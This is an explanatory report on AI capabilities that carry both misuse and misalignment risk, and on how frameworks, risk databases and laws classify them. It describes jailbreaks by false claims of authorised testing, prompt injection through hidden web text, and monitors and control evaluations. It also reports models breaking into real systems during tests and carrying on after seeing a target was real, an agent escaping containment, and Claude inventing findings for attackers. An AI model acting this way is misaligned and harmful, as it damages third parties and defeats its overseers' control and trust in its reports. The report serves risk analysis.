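# AI capabilities that pose both misuse and misalignment risks, and who is responsible for mitigating them

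## Misuse and misalignment, and how one capability can serve both

AI companies and governments sort the severe harms that AI models might cause mainly into misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately directing an AI system to do something its developer does not intend, as when a thief has a model break into a bank's network. Misalignment is harm, or a disposition to harm, that comes from the model acting against its developer's intent without being told to. Some capabilities can lead to both. A model that can break into networks could do so because a thief told it to, or without being told to while carrying out a harmless task. The same is true of the ability to persuade or deceive people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study based on the judgements of 272 experts, lists three possible causes of mass harm from dangerous capabilities: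 malicious people, misaligned systems and system failure. Developers tend to use different tests and safeguards for each cause, so how a harm is classified can determine who is responsible for preventing it.

A capability is the most a model can do, regardless of who wants it done. To measure it, testers add tools, better prompts, extra training and more computing time, because a determined attacker would do the same. A propensity is how often a model does something of its own accord in a given setting. A model might be able to break into nine out of ten test machines (its capability) but attack a machine nobody pointed it at in only one of ten thousand sessions (its propensity). Misuse requires only the capability, since a person supplies the motive, while harm from misalignment requires both capability and propensity. A safeguard is any measure meant to lower the chance or size of harm,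 such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its actions or cutting it off from the internet.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to define exactly where misuse ends and misalignment begins. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divides the risks of advanced AI into four areas.

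| Area | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer" | A model gives wrong answers that stand up to human checking, although it has the information that they are wrong |
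| Mistakes | A short run of outputs directly causes harm that the developer did not intend, and the system did not know that it would | An AI agent running a power grid burns out a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm arises among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one person or system would not have prevented it | Political and economic responsibilities pass to AI systems bit by bit until people have lost control |

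Shah and colleagues wanted to group together harms that similar measures could address, so they deliberately defined their risk areas by abstract features, chiefly which actor has bad intent, rather than by subject. Neither cyber-offence nor loss of human control is therefore an area of its own. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's working rulebook for dangerous capabilities, does sort by subject and puts cyber-offence under misuse.

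Shah and colleagues plan to prevent misuse by keeping bad actors away from dangerous capabilities. Testers check whether a model could do severe damage. If it could, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its users, limits who gets access, and protects its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could copy them and remove the model's refusals. The plan has two defences against misalignment. The first is better supervision in training, with AI systems helping human overseers find faults in a model's work. The second is to assume that training has failed and treat the model as a company treats an employee who may be a spy, with narrow permissions, logs and constant monitoring. The programme leaves out mistakes, which call for ordinary safety engineering, and structural risks, which call for new norms and institutions.

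They call the areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to smuggle out its weights, which would be both misuse and misalignment. They recommend applying the measures from both areas in such cases.

### What rests on three phrases

The word "intentionally" keeps misuse from covering every careless request. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to recover a locked account, without much caring how, and the agent commits a burglary to do it. The user did not ask for the burglary, so the definitions class the case as misalignment or a mistake, depending on what the model knew. Some critics think that hardly any serious harm involves the kind of intention that the label "misuse" suggests. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, thought a likely bad outcome was AI that gives one set of people what they want at the expense of distant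 or future resources that they do not own or care about, without anyone wanting the damage. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk, argues more strongly that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but plenty of people would accept some risk of it for a large personal gain. Replying to the post, Rob Bensinger proposed the plainer test of whether the people who turned the system on wanted the outcome.

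Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a broad sense that has little to do with awareness. Their test is whether the reason for the harm was intrinsic or extrinsic to the system. An intrinsic reason is one the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. The model need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, to pick it up. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings the system had no information about. If a model jokes about death to a user and has no information that the user is at a funeral, that is a mistake. If a model flatters people because human raters rewarded flattery during training, that is misalignment, even without anything like a plan. Much of what engineers would call bugs counts as misalignment under this test. Distinguishing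 misalignment from mistakes also depends on what information the model had, which investigators may find hard to establish afterwards.

The last phrase, "against the intent of the developer", makes the developer's intent the standard for misalignment. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users or society, depending on the context. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes any departure from what developers or users intended, even something as minor as a model advising someone to walk to a car wash.

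Defining misuse and misalignment by the developer's intent matters most when the developer wants the harm. If a laboratory used its own model to attack a rival, the attack would be neither misuse nor misalignment under DeepMind's definitions, because nothing would have gone against the laboratory's intent. This choice also matters when a developer has never stated its intent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is one attempt to state a developer's intent in writing. It ranks OpenAI's fixed rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and those instructions above users' wishes. By default, it gives no authority to text that a model reads on a web page. Without such a record, a finding that a model acted against its developer's intent depends on what the developer later says it intended.

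### The same exploit by four routes

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, usually to gain unauthorized access. Suppose a model writes one, runs it against a hospital's file server and copies the patient records. The code and the damage can be the same whether a person told the model to do this (misuse) or the model did it without anyone intending it to (misalignment).

In the simplest case, a criminal asks a model to commit a theft by hacking. This is misuse, because the criminal intends the harm and the model does what the criminal wants. The developer could prevent it by training the model to refuse, filtering the conversation, or limiting the model's hacking abilities to customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Fear of prison might also deter the criminal. Training the model to follow its user's instructions more faithfully would not help,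 and might make the theft easier.

Suppose instead that the user is a security engineer at a firm that supplies the hospital, and has asked the model to test one of the firm's own machines. The test stalls, and the model runs the exploit on the hospital's server to get a password it needs to continue, although its instructions named only the firm's machine. No human intended the break-in, and the model had been given the limit in its instructions, so this is misalignment by the test that Shah and colleagues use. An identity check would not have prevented the break-in, because the engineer would have passed it. Training that rewards staying within the task, permissions limited to the test machine, and monitoring of the model's actions as well as the user's requests could have helped.

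A stranger can get the same result by deceiving the model. The engineer asks the model to look up some documentation, and one of the pages contains hidden text, written to look like an order from the hospital, that authorises a test of the file server. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The stranger intended the harm, but the misuse definition mentions only users. OpenAI has a different three-way split (misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions). It puts a model misled by a third party under misaligned goals, along with a model that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes the files. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary posted on the web forum LessWrong, calls misaligned goals "a bit of a super-category" and suggests dividing it by why the model attempts the wrong thing, which seems right because these two cases have so little in common.

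The remedy for planted text is to train models to treat it as having no authority and to ask the user before doing anything drastic. This is working to some degree. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records a decline in the success rate of prompt injection, though not its elimination. If the user is the one lying, as when a thief claims to be a licensed tester, the case is misuse again, and the missing safeguard was an identity check.

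It is also possible that nobody intended any harm. The engineer builds a practice network containing an invented hospital but accidentally leaves it connected to the internet, where a real hospital has the same name. The model runs the exploit against the real one. This is a mistake with an extrinsic cause if nothing available to the model distinguished the two hospitals, but under the wide notion of knowledge it is closer to misalignment if the model carried on despite signs that the target was real. Either way, the obvious remedies are to close the network properly and to add what Shah and colleagues call a shield, which checks each action before it takes effect and here could compare the target with a list of permitted ones. They thought it relatively implausible that a mistake alone would do severe harm, partly because defences built to withstand adversaries should also withstand accidents,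 but that reasoning assumes the hospital has such defences.

Had the hospital repaired the flaw, the exploit would have failed no matter who was behind it. A monitor that blocked the exploit whenever a model issued it would also have worked, without anyone having to determine intent. But it would also block the hospital's own security tester, who runs the same code with written permission to find the flaw before a thief does. To distinguish the tester from a thief, a developer has to know something about intent.

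### Ngo's case against the distinction

Misuse and misalignment share so many remedies that it is unclear whether the two categories are worth keeping. Ngo (2024) proposed dropping them in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk that drew on research done at OpenAI. Ngo meant the talk as a provocation, because the other speakers disagreed about whether there were three or four types of AI risk but all included misuse and misalignment. The argument starts from the shift from tools to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Misusing an agent means giving it a goal and letting it act on its own. After that, a model working for a criminal would look in many ways like a model working against its developer's wishes, and the initial instruction may not be the part to focus on.

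Ngo then paired the technical problems. Monitoring a model's behaviour and monitoring its users require much of the same infrastructure. A model that behaves well until it switches to a different policy resembles one in which somebody has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. In both cases, researchers have to find the rare inputs that cause the change. Concealed messages between models and jailbreaking, the use of prompts that get round a model's refusals, both raise the question of whether some input, from another model or from a human, can lead a model to do something bad.

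Ngo argues that, for governance, each category combines threats that have little in common. Misuse includes both terrorists and states building bioweapons. Withholding a model from public release might hinder the terrorists, but a state will have its own models anyway, and a public release might then help the defenders. Similarly, a misaligned model on a single server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one running throughout a major military. Ngo would replace both categories with "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs trying to grab power by illegitimate means, and would sort them by size. On this view, people usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

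Researchers who distinguish misuse from misalignment also support the technical part of this argument. Shah and colleagues include monitoring and access limits in their plans for both. Capability tests also serve both purposes, since a model that cannot carry out an attack cannot do so for a user or on its own. The team describes its "control evaluation", in which testers make the model itself attempt harm to see whether the defences hold, as an extension of the mock attacks it uses against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise finds that layers of safeguards strengthen protection against both misuse and malfunction.

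The best reason to distinguish misuse from misalignment is that the cause of a harm determines its remedy. Shared safeguards apply only while an attack is under way. Before then, a developer has to decide who gets access and what to train. Afterwards, someone has to ban the user, call the police or retrain the model, and the wrong choice leaves the danger in place. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) lists remedies that act on people, including criminal sanctions and keeping malicious actors away from large computing clusters. None of these corrects a model that oversteps an honest engineer's instructions, and correcting that model does not stop the thief, who never depended on a fault in it. OpenAI's safety framework likewise lists safeguards against malicious users separately from those against misaligned models.

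Remedies for misuse may also be closer to ready than remedies for misalignment. *Alignment is not all you need*, another LessWrong post, presents this only as a view a reader might hold. On that view, existing institutions could handle most misuse, much as they stop bioterrorists today, but researchers have worked on misalignment for years and are still not sure how to solve it.

A harder problem for Ngo is that the remedies can work against each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that people can carry out a plan with a powerful AI system, harmful or not, only if the system reliably pursues their goals. Successful alignment therefore makes the system more useful to a would-be dictator. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they hold that techniques without this effect are possible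 in principle. They are discussing hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work, and say only that a milder form of the tradeoff might exist for present systems. Even a milder tradeoff is a reason to track the two risks separately, because a developer who treats them as one cannot see when reducing one increases the other.

Ngo's argument is strongest when a model is already acting, because a monitor should not have to wait to find out who initiated an attack. It is weaker on access, training and blame. The governance examples even count against it, since they sort threats by who is behind them, which is a distinction based on cause.

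Treating misuse and misalignment as separate categories does no harm as long as a capability that belongs to both gets the mitigations for both, as Shah and colleagues advise. Four questions about any framework, law or incident help determine whether companies and lawmakers do this.

- Which evaluation do testers run? A capability test shows what a thief could get out of a model. It takes a propensity test to show whether the model would overstep for an honest user.
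- Which safeguard does the label require? Identity checks and bans act on users, while isolation, narrow permissions and further training act on the model.
- Which deployments does it cover? Strangers can misuse a model once the developer releases it to them, so a rule written with misuse in mind may start at release. A misaligned model can do damage earlier, during testing or when the developer's own staff use it.
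- Which team answers for the result? The people who investigate criminal customers may not be the people who train and contain models, and a case that looks like somebody else's can end up with neither.

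## How risk repositories and laws classify these capabilities

Someone has to put a capability on a list of risks before anyone can ask the four questions about it, and many lists allow only one category per entry. Hacking by a criminal and hacking by a model that oversteps its instructions must then either share a category or go in separate ones, where different people will look for them. Research databases, incident monitors and laws handle this differently.

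### Two codings of the same risk

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set out to merge the many existing lists of AI risks into one (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). They searched for documents that sort AI risks into types and copied the risks into a public database. The first version, in August 2024, held about 770 risks from 43 documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). By March 2026, the database held 1,725 risks from 74 documents (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026).

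Some of these documents sort risks by cause and others by the kind of harm. The team could not fit both into one scheme, so they coded the risks twice, once by cause and once by subject, or "domain".

The causal coding has three fields. Entity records whether a human's or an AI system's decision or action causes the harm. Intent records whether the harm was an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the harm occurs before or after deployment. Slattery and colleagues treat a product as deployed once end users, and not just developers, are using it. Each field also has an "other" option for risks that are unclear or fit both answers.

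Misuse fits into these fields as a human acting intentionally after deployment. This was the most common combination in the April 2025 version of the database, accounting for 18% of all risks. Misalignment has no combination of its own, because no field records what the developer wanted. An AI system can also cause harm "intentionally", because the goal can be the model's. A model that lies to get a higher score would be classified as an AI acting intentionally, and the flattering model in Shah and colleagues' example probably as an AI acting unintentionally, although both are misaligned by Shah and colleagues' test.

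The domain coding has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. Most of them, such as discrimination, privacy and environmental harm, have little to do with the split between misuse and misalignment. The two relevant domains are "malicious actors", with 16% of risks in the April 2025 version, and "AI system safety, failures and limitations", with 26%. In that version, the coders filled in the causal fields differently for the two domains.

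| Subdomain | Domain | Caused by humans | Caused by AI | Other | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Malicious actors | 70% | 12% | 18% | 90% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Malicious actors | 76% | 15% | 9% | 85% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Malicious actors | 79% | 6% | 15% | 81% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | AI system safety | 9% | 72% | 18% | 50% |
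| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | AI system safety | 7% | 91% | 2% | 69% |

The coders attributed 91% of the entries in the last row to AI, which is surprising because the subdomain's definition covers both misuse and misalignment without favouring either cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* currently defines the subdomain as AI systems that develop, access or receive capabilities that increase their potential for mass harm. It lists deception, persuasion and cyber-offence among these capabilities, along with skills such as weapons development and self-proliferation, a model's ability to copy itself to new machines. The possible causes it lists are malicious people, misaligned systems and system failure. The longer description by Slattery and colleagues adds "legitimate" human actors, such as state intelligence agencies, who might direct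 a model to do harm.

The coding rules probably explain this. One person coded each risk, following the wording of the source document without inferring anyone's intent. Documents about dangerous capabilities tend to describe what a model could do, so the coder recorded the AI as the cause. If the documents had said that either a criminal or the model might use the capability, the coder would have followed the rule for mixed causes and put the entries under "other", which has only 2%. The percentages are therefore evidence of how people write about AI risk and can't be used to estimate how often a person or a model will cause the harm.

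Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap, but the coder still has to choose the single most relevant one, so anyone who uses the database as a checklist can miss relevant entries. A bank's fraud team that looks only at malicious actors will find scams and cyberattacks, but not the entries on deception and cyber-offence as dangerous capabilities. Researchers who worry about runaway models and filter for harm caused by AI will miss about 85% of the entries on cyberattacks. Both groups might need the same test of whether a model can break into a network. They also have to be careful with subdomain numbers when comparing notes, because cyberattacks are 4.2 and fraud is 4.3 in the 2025 version of the paper, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative website reverses the two.

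### Coding one break-in

The repository's rules are for risks described in documents, but a real event is a better test of whether two careful people would classify the same case the same way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) describes one of Claude's intrusions into real systems during tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose internet domain matched a fictional target's, and in four runs it continued after recognising that the company was probably real.

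| Field | A reasonable code | What another coder could say |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI, because the model chose to carry on | Human, because people set up the test and left a route to the internet; or "other", because both contributed |
| Intent | Intentional, because the model was trying to break in | Unintentional, because the testers were not trying to harm a real company |
| Timing | Before deployment, because the model was in a test and had no end users there | After deployment, if customers were already using the same model elsewhere |
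| Domain | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks, or a lack of robustness |

Intent is the hardest field to code because the definition refers to "a goal" without specifying whose. The break-in was an expected outcome of pursuing the model's goal, but harm to a real company was an unexpected outcome of pursuing Anthropic's goal, which was to measure how well the model can hack. When a thief uses a model to rob a bank, both readings give the same answer because the thief and the model are pursuing the same goal. They give different answers when a model acts against its developer's intent, so the field is least reliable for misalignment.

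Choosing a domain is no easier. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the malicious actors domain as intentional misuse by bad actors. This event had no bad actor, but a coder looking for the word "cyberattack" would find it only there. The subdomain on AI pursuing its own goals fits the model's disregard for the people running the test, but the model was pursuing the goal it had been given in the test and arguably had none of its own. The "dangerous capabilities" subdomain avoids that problem because it doesn't specify a cause, although it was written for the potential to do mass harm and the damage here was much smaller.

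Even the timing is uncertain. The AI Incident Database notes that Anthropic did not disclose when the incident occurred, only that its incidents went back as far as April 2026. Someone classifying the incident would need the date to tell whether the model already had customers. With the date, they would still have to decide whether testing a released model counts as before or after deployment. A company can face the same problem when a safety rule applies only to deployed models.

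The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify reports of real incidents from the AI Incident Database under these schemes. The model's classifications match a consensus of human experts about as often as two independent experts' classifications match each other. That is a sensible standard for sorting thousands of reports, but it gives little assurance about incidents on which experts would disagree. Malicious actors is the category with the most incidents, followed by AI system safety. People submit the reports voluntarily, so the ranking may partly reflect which events they choose to report.

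### What "malfunction" leaves out

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news of AI incidents. An AI system writes a short explanation of why each event counts as an incident. The OECD warns that these explanations do not represent its official views. They are still worth reading closely because the AI often describes the cause of the incident, and it describes the same cause differently each time.

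Two OECD entries classify Claude's test intrusions differently. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* attributes them to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) attributes the harm to the AI system's "use" and does not mention a malfunction in its explanation. One entry lists the harm as economic and reputational, while the other lists it as affecting reputation and human or fundamental rights.

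The same problem appears in the monitor's entries on the intrusion by OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) gives the cause as "malfunction and unauthorized use", while OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dated a day later, gives it as "direct misuse and malfunction". It is hard to say who the misuser would be, since OpenAI was running its own models in its own test. "Misuse" fits much better in OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), where hackers directed Claude against about 30 organisations.

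"Malfunction" is a poor description of what Claude did, because the model's hacking worked and the fault lay in the test environment, which people had set up wrongly. The network fault explains how the model reached a real company, but not why it continued after recognising that the company was probably real. Anthropic's later review looked beyond the network. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic was most concerned about the reckless behaviour of another model, Claude Mythos 5.

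Someone who saw only the word "malfunction" would isolate the test network properly and stop there. That repair is necessary, but nobody would then have a reason to run a propensity test or ask the model's trainers to change anything. Both OECD entries on Claude list the business function as "ICT management and information security", which also points to the people who manage the network.

The OECD monitor classifies all four of its entries on the Claude and Hugging Face intrusions as "AI Incident", whatever cause is listed. Some of its automatic labels are plainly wrong. The entry that uses "malfunction" lists the AI system's task as detecting events and anomalies, which is closer to a defender's job than an intruder's. The main danger is that somebody will use the entries' explanations to count how many incidents come from misuse and how many from misaligned models. For the 2026 intrusions,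 that count would depend on which entry the person happened to open.

### Four risks side by side in two laws

A law's categories can determine what a company has to test and when it has to tell the authorities. The two most important sets of rules here are the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The code lists four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

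OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary that the EU code calls for. It uses the EU code's four categories. It is separate from the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond what the law requires.

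| Category | What OpenAI includes | Who causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by making them easier for malicious people | Mainly a person using the model |
| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents with these weapons or materials | A person, deliberately or by accident |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations or election interference | Mainly a person using the model |
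| Loss of control | People being unable to direct, change or shut down a model, including when it evades their controls or commits certain serious crimes on its own | The model |

Three of the four categories name a type of harm, while the fourth, loss of control, names a cause. If a model acting on its own brought down a hospital's network, the attack would be cyber offence by subject and loss of control by cause. It is hard to classify under the definition of cyber offence, because a model "enables" an attack when it helps somebody else carry it out. Under loss of control, OpenAI includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but does not list computer hacking. Copying patient records might count as theft, and breaking out of a test environment would count as evading the developer's controls, but an attack that only shut down the hospital's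 computers might be neither.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks, which OpenAI's four definitions omit. It covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The law therefore groups autonomous cyberattacks with other autonomous crimes, while its separate provision on CBRN weapons covers models that give expert-level help. The omission does not necessarily exempt OpenAI from anything, because the company also commits to managing catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. But an employee who classified a new threat using only OpenAI's four definitions might not find a category for an autonomous cyberattack.

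OpenAI's tests are less one-sided than its definitions. OpenAI sorts hacking ability into three tiers. At the lowest, a model offers about as much help as public sources, or gives material technical help with known methods of attack. At the second, it gives small organisations a substantial boost, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. At the top tier, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and execute new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. Because the top tier is defined by what a model can do, it is relevant to both misuse and misalignment. OpenAI describes its tiers in general as covering what a system might "help someone do or might be able to do on its own".

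These tiers describe what a model can do, not its propensity to do it. Even the loss-of-control tiers, which cover autonomy and evasion of monitoring, describe capabilities. A company could therefore place a model in every applicable tier without running a propensity test. There are no tiers yet for harmful manipulation.

### What the categories trigger

The label most clearly affects which deployments fall under the framework written to satisfy the two laws. OpenAI applies that framework's risk assessments and safeguards to models it has deployed externally and, for risks that come from circumventing oversight mechanisms, "in some cases internally". For example, OpenAI's own staff might use a model that can reach the top hacking tier before any customer has access to it. The framework might not apply until release if the company sees the danger only as cyber offence, but it may apply earlier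 if the company sees a danger that the model will evade its overseers. OpenAI could still apply safeguards under its Preparedness Framework in the meantime.

Once a model is covered, the consequences hardly depend on the category. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. It documents its assessments in a report for each model. For models under the EU Act, it will update that report when it has reason to think the grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, which could happen after a serious incident or further training that changes what the model can do. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update.

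OpenAI's response to an incident also depends on how the incident is classified, because the company has one plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. An intrusion by OpenAI's own model could plausibly fall under both. The law may require the company to report some incidents of either type. Under the framework, investigators establish the root cause and the company reports within the required deadlines, but the framework does not list those deadlines.

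California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. Whether an incident must be reported can depend more on the scale of the harm than on its cause. OpenAI's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that broke into a company and read a few hundred database rows would fall far short of that, so the developer might not have to report it on those grounds, whether a person or the model started the attack.

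From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (The Paypers). Working out the cause can take longer. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own models on July 21, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026). For those five days, the public had no confirmation of whether a criminal had directed the AI agent or a developer had lost control of it.

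## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude, and access for vetted users

It is much clearer who wanted the harm in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 than in the Hugging Face intrusion. In mid-September, the company noticed somebody using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish its evidence linking the group to China, so the attribution rests on the company's own investigation.

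Human operators chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work by itself, at times performing several operations per second. The operators stepped in for a few decisions, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it, and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack.

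Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got round the training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and presenting the attacks as defensive testing. The attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, investigators banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The company then improved its cyber classifiers, which are automated filters that check a model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited hacking. It also began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The investigators belonged to Threat Intelligence, a team that handles misuse, and their report does not mention retraining Claude.

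### Claude's own part in the attack

The campaign fits Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse, but the attackers also had to get Claude to treat the work as authorised. Claude's judgement about authorisation was one of Anthropic's defences, and it failed. Developers improve that judgement through training, which is also a main remedy for misalignment.

How much Claude could have known is unclear. Anthropic says Claude did not have access to the wider malicious context. But Claude also sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence, which a defensive test would rarely require. If a single session contained enough information for Claude to work out the truth, part of the case would come close to misalignment under the broad sense of "knowingly" that Shah and colleagues use.

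The same weakness can cause harm when nobody is lying. A model that believes an attacker who claims to be running an authorised test may also believe an honest tester who mistakenly says a network is simulated, as happened when Claude intruded into real systems during tests.

Another of Claude's faults was that it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. Training Claude to report its results more honestly would remove it. This is a small, present-day case of the tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe, in which a more reliable model is also more useful to people who want to do harm.

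### What changed in 2026

The models improved quickly at hacking. One common measure is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must retrieve hidden information from a target machine. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports scores of 27% for a model from August and 76% for one from November 2025.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, found every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, working the way the Chinese group had. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of this method. One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, went after more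 than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In a criminal breach of a software provider, AI agents did nearly all the work, and the thieves took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, so they are not typical of misuse.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although they note that better detection may explain some of the increase. Most of the users still wanted help with preparation. For example, 560 used AI to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside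 a network.

The 2025 espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, even though dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group had set up Claude to link the stages of an attack and make decisions along the way. How much the model did without supervision was therefore the best sign of a dangerous customer, and it also matters when a model oversteps on its own.

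Guru and colleagues, whose job is to catch misuse, also see a reason to look for harm without intent. Their scoring method adds together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact. A more traditional formula would multiply such factors, giving a score of zero whenever one was missing. Adding them lets Guru and colleagues flag a case where an inexperienced user accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself, even though the user's intent is effectively zero.

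### How the safeguards against hackers work

Developers use four main safeguards against people who want to hack with their models.

Refusal training is limited because the model has to judge each request from what the user tells it. Developers can compensate by using what they know about the account. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*, the company trained that model so it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

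Cyber classifiers are a second check, which works even if the user has persuaded the model to help. They run in real time and block activity such as developing malware or writing offensive exploits, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). They also block legitimate work. On Anthropic's generally available models, the safeguards block most cyber work, and the company is still trying to reduce false alarms for programmers writing secure code.

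Developers can monitor accounts for patterns across many requests and ban users. Monitoring caught the 2025 campaign, but only after the group had broken into several networks. Bans also work poorly against someone using another customer's account. In one criminal case in Anthropic's September report, an attacker stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

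Identity checks come before any of this, because a customer has to pass one to get the riskiest abilities.

Only the identity check depends entirely on finding a malicious person. As in the hospital example, classifiers and monitoring can stop an attack even if no such person started it. Removing classifiers for customers who have passed an identity check is therefore risky.

### Fewer filters for approved defenders

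OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless give vetted users less-restricted access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, filters left GPT-5.6 Sol answering only 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted customers, answered 95%.

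OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. By April, the company was moving from restricting what its models do towards verifying who can use them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The programme it now calls Daybreak has a tier for defensive work, Daybreak Blue, and one for offensive-style work such as testing a client's network by attacking it, Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue did not relax restrictions much at first, and its version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2% of the advanced requests in the August tests.

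OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable cybersecurity model, on November 5, 2026. An early research campaign used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Mozilla has since fixed many of them. OpenAI at first gave the model only to a small number of approved customers because it was concerned that attackers could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

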